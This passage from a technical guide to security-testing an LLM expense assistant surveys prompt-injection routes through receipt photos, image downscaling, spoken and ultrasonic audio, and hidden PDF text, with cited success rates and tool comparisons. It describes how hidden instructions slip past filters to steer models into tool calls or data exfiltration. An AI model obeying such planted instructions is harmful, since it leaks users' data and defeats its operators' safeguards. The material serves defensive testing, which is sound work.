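The instruction in the receipt photo reached the model unfiltered because the developer never connected the text-recognition software to the filter. The model also failed, because it followed the instruction in eight runs. Connecting the filter would help, but some instructions would still get through, as happened with the web page.

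The background voice produced no markers, but this is not evidence of safety. The assistant answered the ordinary question correctly only twice, so the conversion probably lost most of the background speech. A clearer recording or a software update could change the result.

A PDF can contain hidden text that an employee cannot see and the company's parser skips, but the model provider's software still passes it to the model. This is a conversion failure, and the developer could fix it by sending images of the pages instead of the PDF.

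In the split version, the receipt contains only the marker, and the PDF contains a request for the word on the receipt. The filter passes the PDF because it looks harmless without the receipt.

If the cause is still unclear, the tester can skip the conversion by pasting the recognised text into the prompt by hand. A large change in the success rate would mean that the form of the input matters as well as its content. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, which followed injected instructions far more often in page transcripts than in page images. So although converting photos to text gives the filter something to check, it can also make any instruction that gets past the filter more effective.

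A test with a harmless marker is a weak guide to how the application will handle more serious attacks. In the same study, Qwen added an attacker's line to its answer in 5% of image cases but replaced the whole answer with the attacker's phrase in 78%. After the marker test, the team should repeat the comparison in the isolated copy, using an instruction that would cause one of the harms in its threat model, such as requesting a colleague's claims.

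### Visible text in images

In 2023, the FigStep attack showed that a model might refuse a harmful request in typed text but answer it when the words appeared in an image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that this weakness persists. Moving entire harmful requests into images raised success rates by an average of 3.7 to 9.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

For prompt injection, the effect tends to be the opposite. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same malicious content as text and as an image. It used AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks and DirectInject, a test set in which a document contains an instruction to call a tool. The table shows success rates for six of the models.

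| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |

The researchers attribute the difference to training. Models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, while images appear in training mainly as material to describe. Models also learn to refuse mainly from text, which would explain why harmful requests can succeed more often in images. A team therefore needs to test harmful requests and injected instructions separately.

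These rates come from fixed attacks in text that the application turned into a plain image. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues say their method offers no protection against an attacker who designs the image. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 100 scanned documents, each paired with an ordinary question. The attacker added a line of text to each image, and an attack counted as successful only if the model made one particular tool call with exactly the right arguments.

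A fixed instruction in plain language had a success rate of 0% on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an automated attacker could revise the text after each response, the rates rose to 47%, 47% and 85%. The attacker could try up to 1,600 images per case, so the higher rates are not per attempt. The results suggest that a few doctored receipts would be a poor test of a strong model.

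Liu, Xu and colleagues found that larger type raised the success rate of the answer-replacement attack on Qwen by more than 25 percentage points, and that a wider page image raised it by a similar amount. Testers should therefore use the image size that the application produces and try several type sizes.

### Text that appears only after resizing

When a program shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel from several original ones. An attacker can arrange the original pixels so that the image looks like an ordinary photo to a person viewing it at full size, but the smaller copy sent to the model contains a written instruction.

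The best-documented case is in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in August 2025. In the main demonstration, a user uploaded an apparently harmless image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The software shrank the image without showing the user a preview. Shrinking it revealed hidden text, which led the model to email data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker.

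The attack also depended on the assistant's permissions. Gemini CLI was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the default configuration for that connection approved every tool call without asking the user. If the user had needed to approve the email, the hidden text could still have reached the model, but the user could have stopped the email.

Trail of Bits reports that similar attacks worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image even though the model received the smaller one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attacks worked.

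To test the expense assistant, the team can save the reduced image that goes to the model and run text recognition on both it and the full-size original. Words that appear only in the reduced image are a finding, even if the model doesn't follow them. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a similar control, counting an attack only if a model recovers the hidden content from the reduced image but not from the full-size one.

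That study shrinks images from 512 to 64 pixels across, far more than most applications would need, and then evaluates them at three sizes in between. An image made for one size or resizing method may fail with another, so the team should repeat the test after changing either. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports success rates of 84.5% for images adapted to the model's responses and 32.1% for fixed ones, but this is a small preprint and the figures need confirmation.

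Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If the program must change an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. The company considers user confirmation for sensitive tool calls the stronger defence, because it also works against other kinds of injection. Conversions other than resizing are also worth testing. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a related talk at Black Hat Europe (2025), also lists audio transformations.

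### Learned perturbations

An attacker can also use a model to calculate changes to an image's pixels that should steer the answer without adding readable text. These changes work best on the model used to calculate them. Chen and colleagues tried three methods on models that the attacker could not inspect. Two never worked, and the third made a model call the attacker's chosen tool in at most 10% of cases.

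Such changes can still spoil an answer. *VisInject* (2026) labelled only 17 of 6,615 response pairs as partial injections. In one, a small open model described an altered shipping bill as a payment receipt and invented bank details. In the expense assistant, a similar error could change the amount of a claim.

The tester should look for the attacker's instruction and also compare the merchant, date and total from the clean and altered images. These tests can usually wait until the team has covered visible text and resizing, but they deserve higher priority if the company uses an open model, because an attacker can download it and calculate the image changes directly.

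### Spoken instructions and altered sound

Ordinary synthetic speech is a good starting point for audio tests. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) found that text jailbreaks converted to speech worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes benchmarks that vary pitch, speed, accent and tone. A team can add these variations after testing ordinary speech.

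The expense assistant also needs tests with two people speaking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) mixed attackers' spoken instructions with users' ordinary requests and gave the recordings to 11 models with simulated tools. The table shows how often a model followed the attacker in seven of the ten conditions.

| Attacker's speech | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o-audio |
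|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Regional dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 78.5% | 37.0% |
| Disguised as background noise | 49.0% | 74.0% | 45.0% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| Carried on an ultrasonic signal | 81.6% | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

The table of results has no row for plain speech in the user's own language, so it is unclear how much the dialect or foreign language helped the attacker. A team should include that comparison in its own test. The models tested are also no longer the latest, and an LLM judge decided which attacks had succeeded.

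A model that understands its inputs poorly can again look safe. Across all ten conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average attack rate, 27%, but it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests correctly when there was no attack. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, 69%, and carried out 93% of ordinary requests correctly.

The rates in the table come from generated audio files. In separate tests with physical devices, attack success generally fell with distance, and inaudible attacks weakened more than foreign or accented speech. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) examines another kind of altered signal, in which listeners do not notice the change. To test voice notes, the tester should send these signals through the recording app and compression that employees use.

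Control recordings, which contain no attack, should include background conversation. Liu, Li and colleagues built a filter that separates the voices in a recording and blocks commands from a second speaker. It cut the success rate of foreign-language attacks from 72% to 29%, but it also blocked 35% of legitimate requests recorded with noise from an office meeting. A company might accept that error rate for bank transfers but not for questions about taxi receipts.

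Transcription can also add words that nobody said. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tampered with two speech models so that they added a bank-transfer instruction to one person's transcripts. All four agents tested then made harmful transfers. This is a conversion failure, because the agent received the instruction as part of the user's message. Testers can look for added text by comparing transcripts with the recordings, but it may appear for only one speaker, so they would probably miss it if they used only a few recordings of their own voices.

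### Hidden text in documents

A PDF can contain text that is white, microscopic or outside the visible page. The parser may extract all of it without recording its colour, size or position, so the filter doesn't receive the best evidence that somebody hid it.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested detectors for hidden instructions on generated one-page PDFs. PromptGuard, a filter that received only the extracted text, found 25% of the files with hidden instructions. A detector that also used the PDF's structure found 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files.

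The benchmark also shows how easily a test set can mislead. Another text-only classifier got a perfect score, but an audit found that it relied partly on wording the researchers' own generator had added. Even the better detector did worse than guessing on a hiding method left out of its training, scoring an injected file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time.

Murray's PhantomLint takes a simpler approach that a team can adapt for its own parity test. It looks for suspicious phrases in the extracted text, makes an image of the part of the page where each phrase should appear, and runs text recognition on it. If text recognition doesn't find the phrase, the tool reports hidden text. The tool blurs low-contrast areas before running text recognition, which can otherwise pick up faint words that people overlook.

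PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them. Murray had collected many of these documents by searching for phrases similar to those on the tool's own list, so the result is only weak evidence that it can detect unfamiliar wording. The tool also flagged three of 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, and all three were false alarms. The conference's organisers had earlier reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either somebody had removed them or the tool missed them.

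For invoices, the team can compare all extracted text with the visible page, without first looking for suspicious phrases. This will produce more false alarms, because scanned invoices often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. A mismatch in the total or bank details is still worth investigating, even if the file contains no instruction to the model.

### Models alone and deployed applications

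Most of these rates come from testing a model in a harness with a simple prompt and simulated tools. They can help a company choose a model, but only a parity test on the deployed application includes its resizing, filters and approval steps.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents under more realistic conditions by giving them ordinary tasks on copies of five websites and messaging services. An agent that used Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, to control a computer completed the attacker's task in 17% of cases on the news site and 46% on the messaging service.

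Attacks on the browser-only agents had success rates as high as 100%, but those agents could also read the injected text in the pages' code, so their results do not isolate the effect of images. The employee's task also made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when asked to reply to emails, but in 17% when asked to summarise them.

Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a public chat channel. Text alone never made GPT-5.5 carry out the attack, but text and an image together succeeded in 90% of cases. They then used one of the images, with a text message, to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script. Testing text and images separately could have missed this flaw.

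There is still little evidence from deployed products. Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on several products, Chen and colleagues on one real agent, and Liu, Li and colleagues on a commercial smartphone assistant. These demonstrations show that real products can fail, but not how often deployed applications fail in general. The expense assistant's testers therefore should not report a published percentage as an estimate of the assistant's risk.

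### What boundary testing misses

A parity test can pass even when the code behind the channel is unsafe. The team still needs a static audit to find the SQL flaw in the query tool, and fuzzing to check whether a malformed photo or recording can exploit the decoder.

An attack may also work on a digital file but fail in practice. A camera can blur the small details that an image attack relies on, a microphone may not pick up an ultrasonic signal, and compression can remove either. If the attacker is a merchant, the tester should print the receipt containing the attack, photograph it with an ordinary phone and upload the photo through the application's form.

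But a dishonest employee can upload a prepared image directly, and a hotel can email a PDF, without either file passing through a camera. When testing for these attacks, the tester should use the original file, because printing and photographing it could destroy an attack that would have worked.

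## Measuring detection rates against known vulnerabilities

If a testing method finds nothing in the expense assistant, the assistant may be sound or the method may be weak. The team can measure the method's detection rate by running it on applications with documented or planted flaws and counting how many of those flaws it finds.

### Recall, precision and attack success rate

Suppose a colleague plants ten flaws in a copy of the expense assistant without telling the testers where they are. A static audit produces 14 reports. Seven each describe a different planted flaw, and the other seven are false alarms. The audit's recall is 7/10, or 70%, and its precision is 7/14, or 50%.

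A red team then uploads 400 doctored receipts to the same copy, and 20 of them work. This 5% attack success rate measures how often those receipts work against the assistant. If a developer repairs the query tool, the rate may fall to zero even though the red team is just as skilled as before. The rate also doesn't show how many of the ten flaws the team found, because all 20 successful receipts could have exploited the same flaw.

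Public suites such as AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench supply simulated tasks, tools and attacks, and mainly measure how often the agent does what the attacker wants. They don't include a list of faulty lines or missing checks to compare with a tester's findings.

Researchers can also use such a suite to compare attack methods against the same agent. The VeriGrey fuzzer paper does this on AgentDojo. The comparison shows which method is better, but not the recall of either, because nobody knows in how many of the cases a perfect attacker would succeed.

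To measure recall, the team needs a rule for what counts as a find. A report that names the right file but the wrong cause should not count. If a repaired version of the application exists, the team can run the method on that too, since a method that still reports the flaw after the repair probably never detected it. For fuzzing and red-teaming, the team should state the time allowed, because more time allows more attempts, which usually raises recall.

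Precision depends heavily on how common flaws are in the code. Suppose a method flags 77% of flawed paths and 5% of harmless ones. About 94% of its reports are correct in a test set where half the paths are flawed, but only 13% are correct in code where one path in a hundred is flawed.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) measured both recall and false alarms in conventional software. General-purpose AI agents had the highest recall on 265 known flaws, while the specialised LLM-based detectors had limited recall. On real projects, many of the specialised and traditional tools produced a high proportion of false alarms. A team should therefore measure recall on known flaws and precision on code like its own.

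### Where known flaws come from

| Source of the flaws | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisories | Real flaws in real software | Includes only flaws that somebody looked for, reported and published |
| Reproduced cases | A working test confirms each flaw | Leaves out flaws that are hard to install or trigger |
| Planted flaws | The team has a full list of what it planted and can cover any input channel | Reflects the planter's imagination, and the flaws may be unusually easy to find |

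In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu collected 50 GitHub advisories published up to June 2025. Of these, 21 concern applications built around an LLM, and 29 concern inference frameworks, which run models on local hardware. The researchers had selected 89 popular applications, but all 21 application advisories came from ten of them. Perhaps the other 79 had no serious flaws, or perhaps nobody had looked for and published any.

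The applications and the inference frameworks had very different flaws. The most common in the applications were server-side request forgery (SSRF), with six advisories, and stored cross-site scripting, with five. In stored cross-site scripting, an application saves an attacker's script and later runs it in another user's browser. The frameworks had ten denial-of-service flaws and seven that allowed remote code execution. A single recall figure for all 50 would mostly reflect how well a tool handles inference frameworks, which may be irrelevant to a company that uses a model through an outside provider.

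Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classed only three flaws as specific to LLMs, and all three came from conventional weaknesses such as a missing access check. They applied that label to flaws that harm the model's data or behaviour, so the count doesn't measure how many attacks pass through the model. Selecting flaws by weakness type would also distort the set, because 18 of the 50 advisories have no CWE identifier.

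*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies flaws that an attacker can exploit only through an LLM. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 public vulnerability records for 230 open-source components and found 41 such flaws (1.4%). They also found 75 vulnerabilities in LLM-integrated systems that an attacker could exploit without the model. In an earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, only 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities required an LLM to exploit.

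Shen and colleagues found a much higher share in their study of agents, where 52 of 221 vulnerabilities involved model output that reached a tool. The difference is probably mainly due to the software each group studied. Ma and colleagues included general-purpose libraries, such as one for loading and running models, while Shen and colleagues included only agent applications. Ma and colleagues also excluded cases with insufficient evidence.

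Their dataset, LiLCVE, also consists of reproduced vulnerabilities. For each one, they built a test from a published demonstration of the attack, then created variants and kept only those that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one. The tests replay fixed attack payloads because a model's output varies.

Replaying payloads makes the tests repeatable but skips the step where an attacker must get the model to produce the malicious output. LiLCVE is therefore suitable for measuring the recall of a static audit or an assumed-breach test, but not for judging how well a red team can manipulate a model. Ma and colleagues used it to evaluate automatic repair, so they do not report recall for any detection method.

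A team can fill some of the gaps with planted flaws. For the expense assistant, a colleague could remove the employee check from the query tool in one copy, put an access key in the template of another, and disconnect the PDF filter in a third. Separate copies prevent one flaw from hiding another. The colleague should also include some unaltered copies, so that testers who report a problem in every copy don't get a perfect score.

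### Prompt injection in the public record

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 combines a practitioner vote with data on real incidents. Invicti (2026), a security company, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, classified 6,639, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, and RockCyber ranks it twelfth by incidents.

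OWASP explains the low incident count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers rarely succeeded or if victims rarely noticed.

The way flaws are classified may explain part of the gap. If a receipt makes a model produce malicious SQL, MITRE's advice would lead an analyst to file the flaw as SQL injection. But if the receipt makes the model misuse a tool that works as designed, there may be no faulty line of code and no software release to list in an advisory. A company that finds such an attack on an internal assistant also has little reason to publish it.

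A test set built from public records will contain few prompt injections, and most of those will probably exploit an identifiable code flaw. Suppose a set has 100 flaws and only two are injections that misuse a working tool. A method that misses both but finds the other 98 has a recall of 98%. The team should report recall and the number of cases for each type of flaw, and plant more flaws of the types that are rare in public records.

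Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. OWASP found that it is among the most frequent causes of incidents, but voters ranked it much lower. Methods that look for a dangerous function call would miss it.

### TaintP2X, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz on 35 known flaws

He et al. tested TaintP2X, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz on 35 known flaws in which model output reaches a dangerous operation. TaintP2X traces data through code, LLMSmith looks for chains of function calls, and AgentFuzz sends prompts to a running agent. TaintP2X found 27 of the flaws (77.1%), LLMSmith found 17, and AgentFuzz found 7.

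TaintP2X's developers assembled the set themselves. They took 17 flaws from the work on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz. Two of them found the other 18 by searching a bug-bounty platform and two vulnerability databases for terms such as "prompt injection". The first 17 should, if anything, favour the rival tools, but TaintP2X's measured recall would be too high if its developers consulted any of the 35 flaws while compiling their lists of sources and sinks.

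The scores also depend on how many flaws each tool could analyse. For each tool, the table gives the number of flaws found out of the number it could analyse, counted from the paper's case-by-case results.

| Type of flaw | TaintP2X | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 18 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 |
| SQL injection | 4 of 7 | None analysed | 3 of 3 |
| Reading or writing files | 4 of 4 | None analysed | 0 of 4 |
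| SSRF | 1 of 2 | None analysed | 1 of 1 |
| All | 27 of 35 | 17 of 22 | 7 of 12 |

He and colleagues report that the rival tools often failed to set up and run a test environment automatically, and count those cases as misses. They also mention unsupported frameworks and programming languages, and types of flaw that a tool doesn't cover. LLMSmith covers only code injection, one of the four types, and the 13 cases it couldn't analyse were all of the other three types.

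AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 cases, 20 of which were in LangChain, LlamaIndex or LiteLLM. These are libraries, so somebody would have to build an application around each one before AgentFuzz could send any prompts. That is a real drawback for a company that wants to test libraries, but these 20 cases are weak evidence of how AgentFuzz would perform on a working assistant.

When TaintP2X is compared with LLMSmith or AgentFuzz on only the cases that both tools could analyse, the differences are small. LLMSmith found 17 of the 22 code injection flaws and TaintP2X found 18. Of the 12 cases that AgentFuzz could analyse, it found seven and TaintP2X found ten. Four of those 12 were file flaws, and AgentFuzz's list of sinks doesn't include ordinary file operations. Of the other eight, AgentFuzz found seven and TaintP2X found six.

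All of these numbers are small, so chance could have changed the order. If 27 of 35 flaws were a random sample of a tool's results, a 95% interval for its recall could be calculated with Wilson's formula:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is 27/35, *n* is 35 and *z* is 1.96. The centre is 74.5% and the half-width is 13.5 points, so the interval runs from about 61% to 88%. A team would need about 270 flaws to measure a recall of 77% to within five points, but LiLCVE has only 41 that require an LLM.

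Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 35 flaws are not independent. LangChain's packages account for 14 of them, and LlamaIndex and Vanna for five each. If TaintP2X handles LangChain's style of code unusually well, that would raise its score considerably. The result is weaker evidence about applications that use none of these packages.

The set also seems to contain an error. It lists CVE-2025-27135 as a LangChain flaw, but the identifier also appears in Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' dataset, which doesn't include LangChain. Their counts indicate that it belongs to RAGFlow, a document-search application. TaintP2X got credit for this case, and leaving it out lowers the recall only slightly, to 26 of 34 (76%), but anyone who reuses a known-vulnerability set should check which application each identifier belongs to.

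The eight flaws that TaintP2X missed were four code injections, three SQL injections and one SSRF. He and colleagues don't explain them individually, but they attribute missed flaws in general to the static analyser's difficulty with code that is constructed only at run time. The steps that remove false alarms may also have discarded some real flaws, as they did in the large scan of GitHub repositories. LLMSmith found two of the eight and AgentFuzz found another two, so existing tools could detect at least half of them.

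The 35-flaw set contains no harmless cases, so it can't measure precision. The 68% precision for TaintP2X (95% interval about 59% to 76%) comes from the GitHub scan, in which 78 of 114 reports were real. Combining this precision with the 77% recall into a single score would be misleading, because the two figures come from different collections of code.

### Static analysis or a running application?

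Liu and colleagues, who developed AgentFuzz, argue that static tools raise too many false alarms because they can't produce a working attack to confirm a finding. As evidence, they ran LLMSmith on their 20 agents. It made 342 reports, but only ten were real, a precision of 2.9%. All 34 of AgentFuzz's reports were real.

Some of LLMSmith's false alarms involved data that users couldn't control. In others, LLMSmith matched function names incorrectly and connected pieces of code that never call each other, or missed a developer's check. These errors are a serious problem for anyone who has to read 342 reports, but they are evidence against LLMSmith's call-chain approach, not against static analysis in general. TaintP2X, which traces the data itself, had a precision of 68% on its own set of repositories.

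LLMSmith's precision also varies with the software. Its developers reported 13.7% false positives on frameworks, but Liu and colleagues measured 97% on agents. In an agent framework, a function that executes code often receives model output, while a large application may use the same function for many harmless purposes. A tool's published precision is therefore a poor guide for a team unless the tool was tested on software similar to the team's own.

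The comparison also gives a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz and 29% for LLMSmith. Liu and colleagues measured recall against the 35 flaws pooled from the two tools' own findings because they couldn't find enough public demonstrations of suitable flaws. AgentFuzz contributed nearly every flaw in that set, including all ten that LLMSmith found, so its recall was bound to be high.

The researchers' manual review of code that AgentFuzz had not flagged is better evidence. AgentFuzz's recall would be about 77% if it missed about ten flaws, as estimated, but only 40% if it missed about 50, the upper limit.

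LLMSmith missed 25 flaws in the pooled set. Nine involved functions chosen at run time, which are a weakness of static analysis itself. The other 16 involved sinks missing from LLMSmith's list, which had only three functions. A longer list could fix that without running the application.

He and colleagues object, conversely, that dynamic testing doesn't scale because somebody must install and run each application. Their best evidence is that they scanned 4,772 repositories, while Liu and colleagues tested 20 agents. AgentFuzz's score of seven out of 35 also supports this, since most of the cases it missed never ran, but the score doesn't show that fuzzing misses flaws in applications that do run.

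Neither study shows which approach has higher recall on a working application. Measuring that would require independently documented flaws in applications that both tools support, and the existing comparison has only eight such cases once the file flaws are excluded. The complaint by He and colleagues hardly matters for the expense assistant, because the team already has a running copy, but it would matter a great deal to a company with 300 internal applications and no test installations.

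### Counting the same flaw twice

Public databases often list the same vulnerability under different identifiers. Ma and colleagues retrieved 3,790 records from three databases and were left with 2,888 after removing duplicates. They merged records that listed each other as aliases, then merged records that linked to the same code change or discussion, and finally checked unclear cases by hand.

Different identifiers can also refer to attacks on the same faulty line of code. Suppose five of a set's ten entries come from one such line and the other five have separate causes. A tool that finds only that line gets a recall of 50% if the team counts entries, but 17% if it counts the six causes. He and colleagues removed duplicates from their set, but some remaining entries may be related, such as two code injection flaws in consecutive versions of PandasAI that have consecutive CVE identifiers.

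Counting by cause is usually best for recall, because one repair removes all five entries. Recording each attack route separately can still be useful, since a developer may block one and leave another open.

### When the model already knows the answer

The training data behind an LLM-based tool may include a vulnerability's advisory or even the repaired code. The tool can then recognise the flaw without analysing the code, so its recall on old flaws will overstate how well it finds new ones. *OpenAnt* (2026) raises this concern about long-established benchmarks such as the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of synthetic flaws. It cites research in which detection accuracy was on average 10.5% higher on synthetic sets than on real-world ones. Memorisation could explain part of that gap, but synthetic flaws may also be easier to detect.

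TaintP2X has a limited version of this problem. It used DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and 32 of the 35 flaws in its test have CVE identifiers from 2023 or 2024, so the model may have learned about some of them in training. This could have affected the model's judgements about wrappers and checks, but not the conventional program that traces the data. AgentFuzz's 34 findings were previously unknown, so its models could not have memorised advisories about them.

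*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes AnonVul, a set of 132 recent business-logic flaws in applications. Its developers removed clues to each program's identity while keeping the behaviour that makes it vulnerable. AI agents have to exploit the flaws in a running copy of the program, either from outside or with some inside information. AnonVul isn't specific to LLM-integrated applications, but a team can use the same approach on a smaller scale by renaming the packages, functions and files in a known case. If a tool finds the flaw under the original names but not the new ones, memorisation is a likely cause.

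Using flaws published after the model's training data ends also helps, although a later model may have been trained on those too. Planted flaws stay useful longer if the team keeps them out of public repositories and checks that the model provider doesn't train on submitted code.

### Test sets for prompts, images and sound

Most sets of known vulnerabilities cover code. For prompt templates, the closest equivalent is the collection of placeholder-sink pairs that Xu, Meng and colleagues labelled by hand. It includes harmless pairs, so testers can use it to measure precision as well as recall, although many of its real flaws came from five files.

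CrackedPDFs, from 2026, does something similar for documents. Its better detector's results work out to 93% precision, but a third of the test files contained hidden instructions. If only one invoice in a thousand did, the same error rates would produce about 40 false alarms for every real find.

These figures describe a filter that looks for malicious files. A tester also needs to know whether boundary testing can find faults in the application's conversion steps. The 2026 image and audio studies mostly measure how often attacks succeed against particular models, so they can supply test inputs but not a recall figure for the tester.

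The team can measure this itself by planting conversion faults. In one copy of the expense assistant, the filter could check the full-size receipt while the model receives a smaller version. In another, the transcript could omit the second speaker in a voice note. The testers would then try to identify the faulty copies and the step that failed in each. With only ten planted faults, even finding all ten would leave a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100% for the detection rate, so the team should add new faults each time it repeats the exercise.

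## Combining the methods into one testing programme

A static audit can show that the expense assistant's query tool accepts any employee number, but not whether a hotel's web page can make the model supply one. A red team may prove that the web page attack works but never try a second tool with the same fault. Running the methods as one programme covers more of these gaps. It also saves work, because testers can use each method's results to choose targets for the next.

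### Order of work and handoffs

| Stage | What it produces | Who uses the results |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | Coverage table; list of tools, accounts and input channels | Everyone |
| Static audit | Sinks that model output can reach; placeholders that outsiders control; sentences in the prompt that serve as safeguards | Fuzzing aims at the sinks through those placeholders; red-teamers try to break each safeguard |
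| Assumed-breach calls | Tools that accept a hostile argument | Developers, who can start repairs at once |
| Fuzzing | Traces of the tools the model called and their arguments; sinks that no input reached | Red-teamers plan attacks with the reachable tools; the auditor rechecks the unreached sinks |
| Multi-modal boundary testing | Channels that carry text past the filter | Red-teamers, who need a way to deliver instructions |
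| Red-team testing | Complete attacks; harms that nobody had listed | The auditor looks for the same weakness elsewhere |
| Retesting | A regression test for every confirmed flaw | Whoever approves later releases |

For the expense assistant, the auditor reports that the merchant's name reaches the database command and that outsiders control the receipt text. The fuzzer therefore starts with questions and receipts that name merchants. Its traces show that a question about hotel prices makes the model call the query tool and then the page-fetching tool. A red-teamer can use that sequence to send claims data out through a planted price list. Once the attack works, the auditor searches the other tools for identifiers that come from the model but should come from the login session.

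The audit comes early because it doesn't need a running copy of the application and its results don't depend on model output, which varies between runs. Boundary testing can run alongside fuzzing, since both need only the instrumented copy.

Handoffs also pass on mistakes. If the auditor overlooks a sink, a fuzzer that works from the auditor's list will never target it. The team can reduce this risk by having one red-teamer work without the audit notes for the first two days, and by giving the fuzzer some ordinary questions unrelated to the listed sinks.

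### Which method suits which flaw

The ratings below are a judgement based on how each method works and on studies of individual methods. Nobody has measured the methods side by side.

| Type of flaw | Static audit | Fuzzing | Red-team testing | Boundary testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output reaches a command or query unchecked | Strong | Strong if an input reaches the sink | Some | Some, through its own channels |
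| Tool does not check who owns a record | Strong if someone reads each tool | Weak without a planted secret | Strong | Weak |
| Account or tool has excessive permissions | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Secret in a prompt template | Strong | Some, with a planted secret | Some | Weak |
| Harmless tools combine into a harmful sequence | Some | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Stored text causes harm in a later session | Some | Weak | Strong | Weak |
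| Runaway memory, disk space or model costs | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Model follows injected instructions | None | Strong for varied wording | Strong | Strong for images, sound and documents |
| Filter and model receive different content | Some | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Malformed file exploits a decoder | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Harm that nobody had specified | Weak | None | Strong | Weak |

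A company that buys only red-team testing may miss simple flaws, even though this method has the most "strong" ratings in the harder rows. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers for conventional software, warns that penetration testing can reveal complex flaws yet overlook simple ones that automated tools detect systematically. For example, a red-teamer who spends a week on an elaborate injection may never open the template that contains the database key.

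### ChainFuzzer with parts removed

ChainFuzzer joins two of the four methods. It analyses the code for risky combinations of tools, then fuzzes them. Wu and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing one part at a time (ablation).

| Version | Flaws found | Loss | Types of sink covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ChainFuzzer | 365 | – | 5 |
| Without chain extraction | 63 | 302 | 3 |
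| Without prompt repair | 96 | 269 | 4 |
| Without input variation | 132 | 233 | 5 |

Removing chain extraction causes the largest loss because this step looks for combinations of tools, and without it the fuzzer can test only one tool at a time. The full version found 63 flaws that needed a single tool, and 63 flaws remained without chain extraction. The result therefore shows how many of the findings need several tools, but not whether this way of choosing combinations is better than another. That would require a comparison with, say, randomly chosen chains.

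The other two losses are more informative because they were not inevitable from the fuzzer's design. Without prompt repair, the fuzzer still had its list of chains, but the agent usually didn't follow the first-draft prompts well enough. The 96 flaws it still found are 26% of the total, close to the 27% of runs in which first-draft prompts completed their chains in a separate test. Without input variation, the fuzzer still found flaws in all five types of sink, so variation mainly helped to confirm more flaws of types it could already find.

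The three losses add up to 804, more than twice the 365 flaws, because finding many of the flaws requires more than one part. We therefore cannot credit each part with a separate share of the flaws, and the same is true of methods in a programme where each method uses results from the one before.

The ablation and AgentFuzz's better performance with code-based seeds both support giving the results of code analysis to a fuzzer. Neither experiment included red-team or boundary testing.

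### An example with 40 planted flaws

In this invented example, a colleague plants 40 flaws in copies of the expense assistant: 14 in the code, 10 in prompts and tools, 10 that appear only in multi-step behaviour, and 6 in the media channels. Four testers each apply one method without seeing the others' results.

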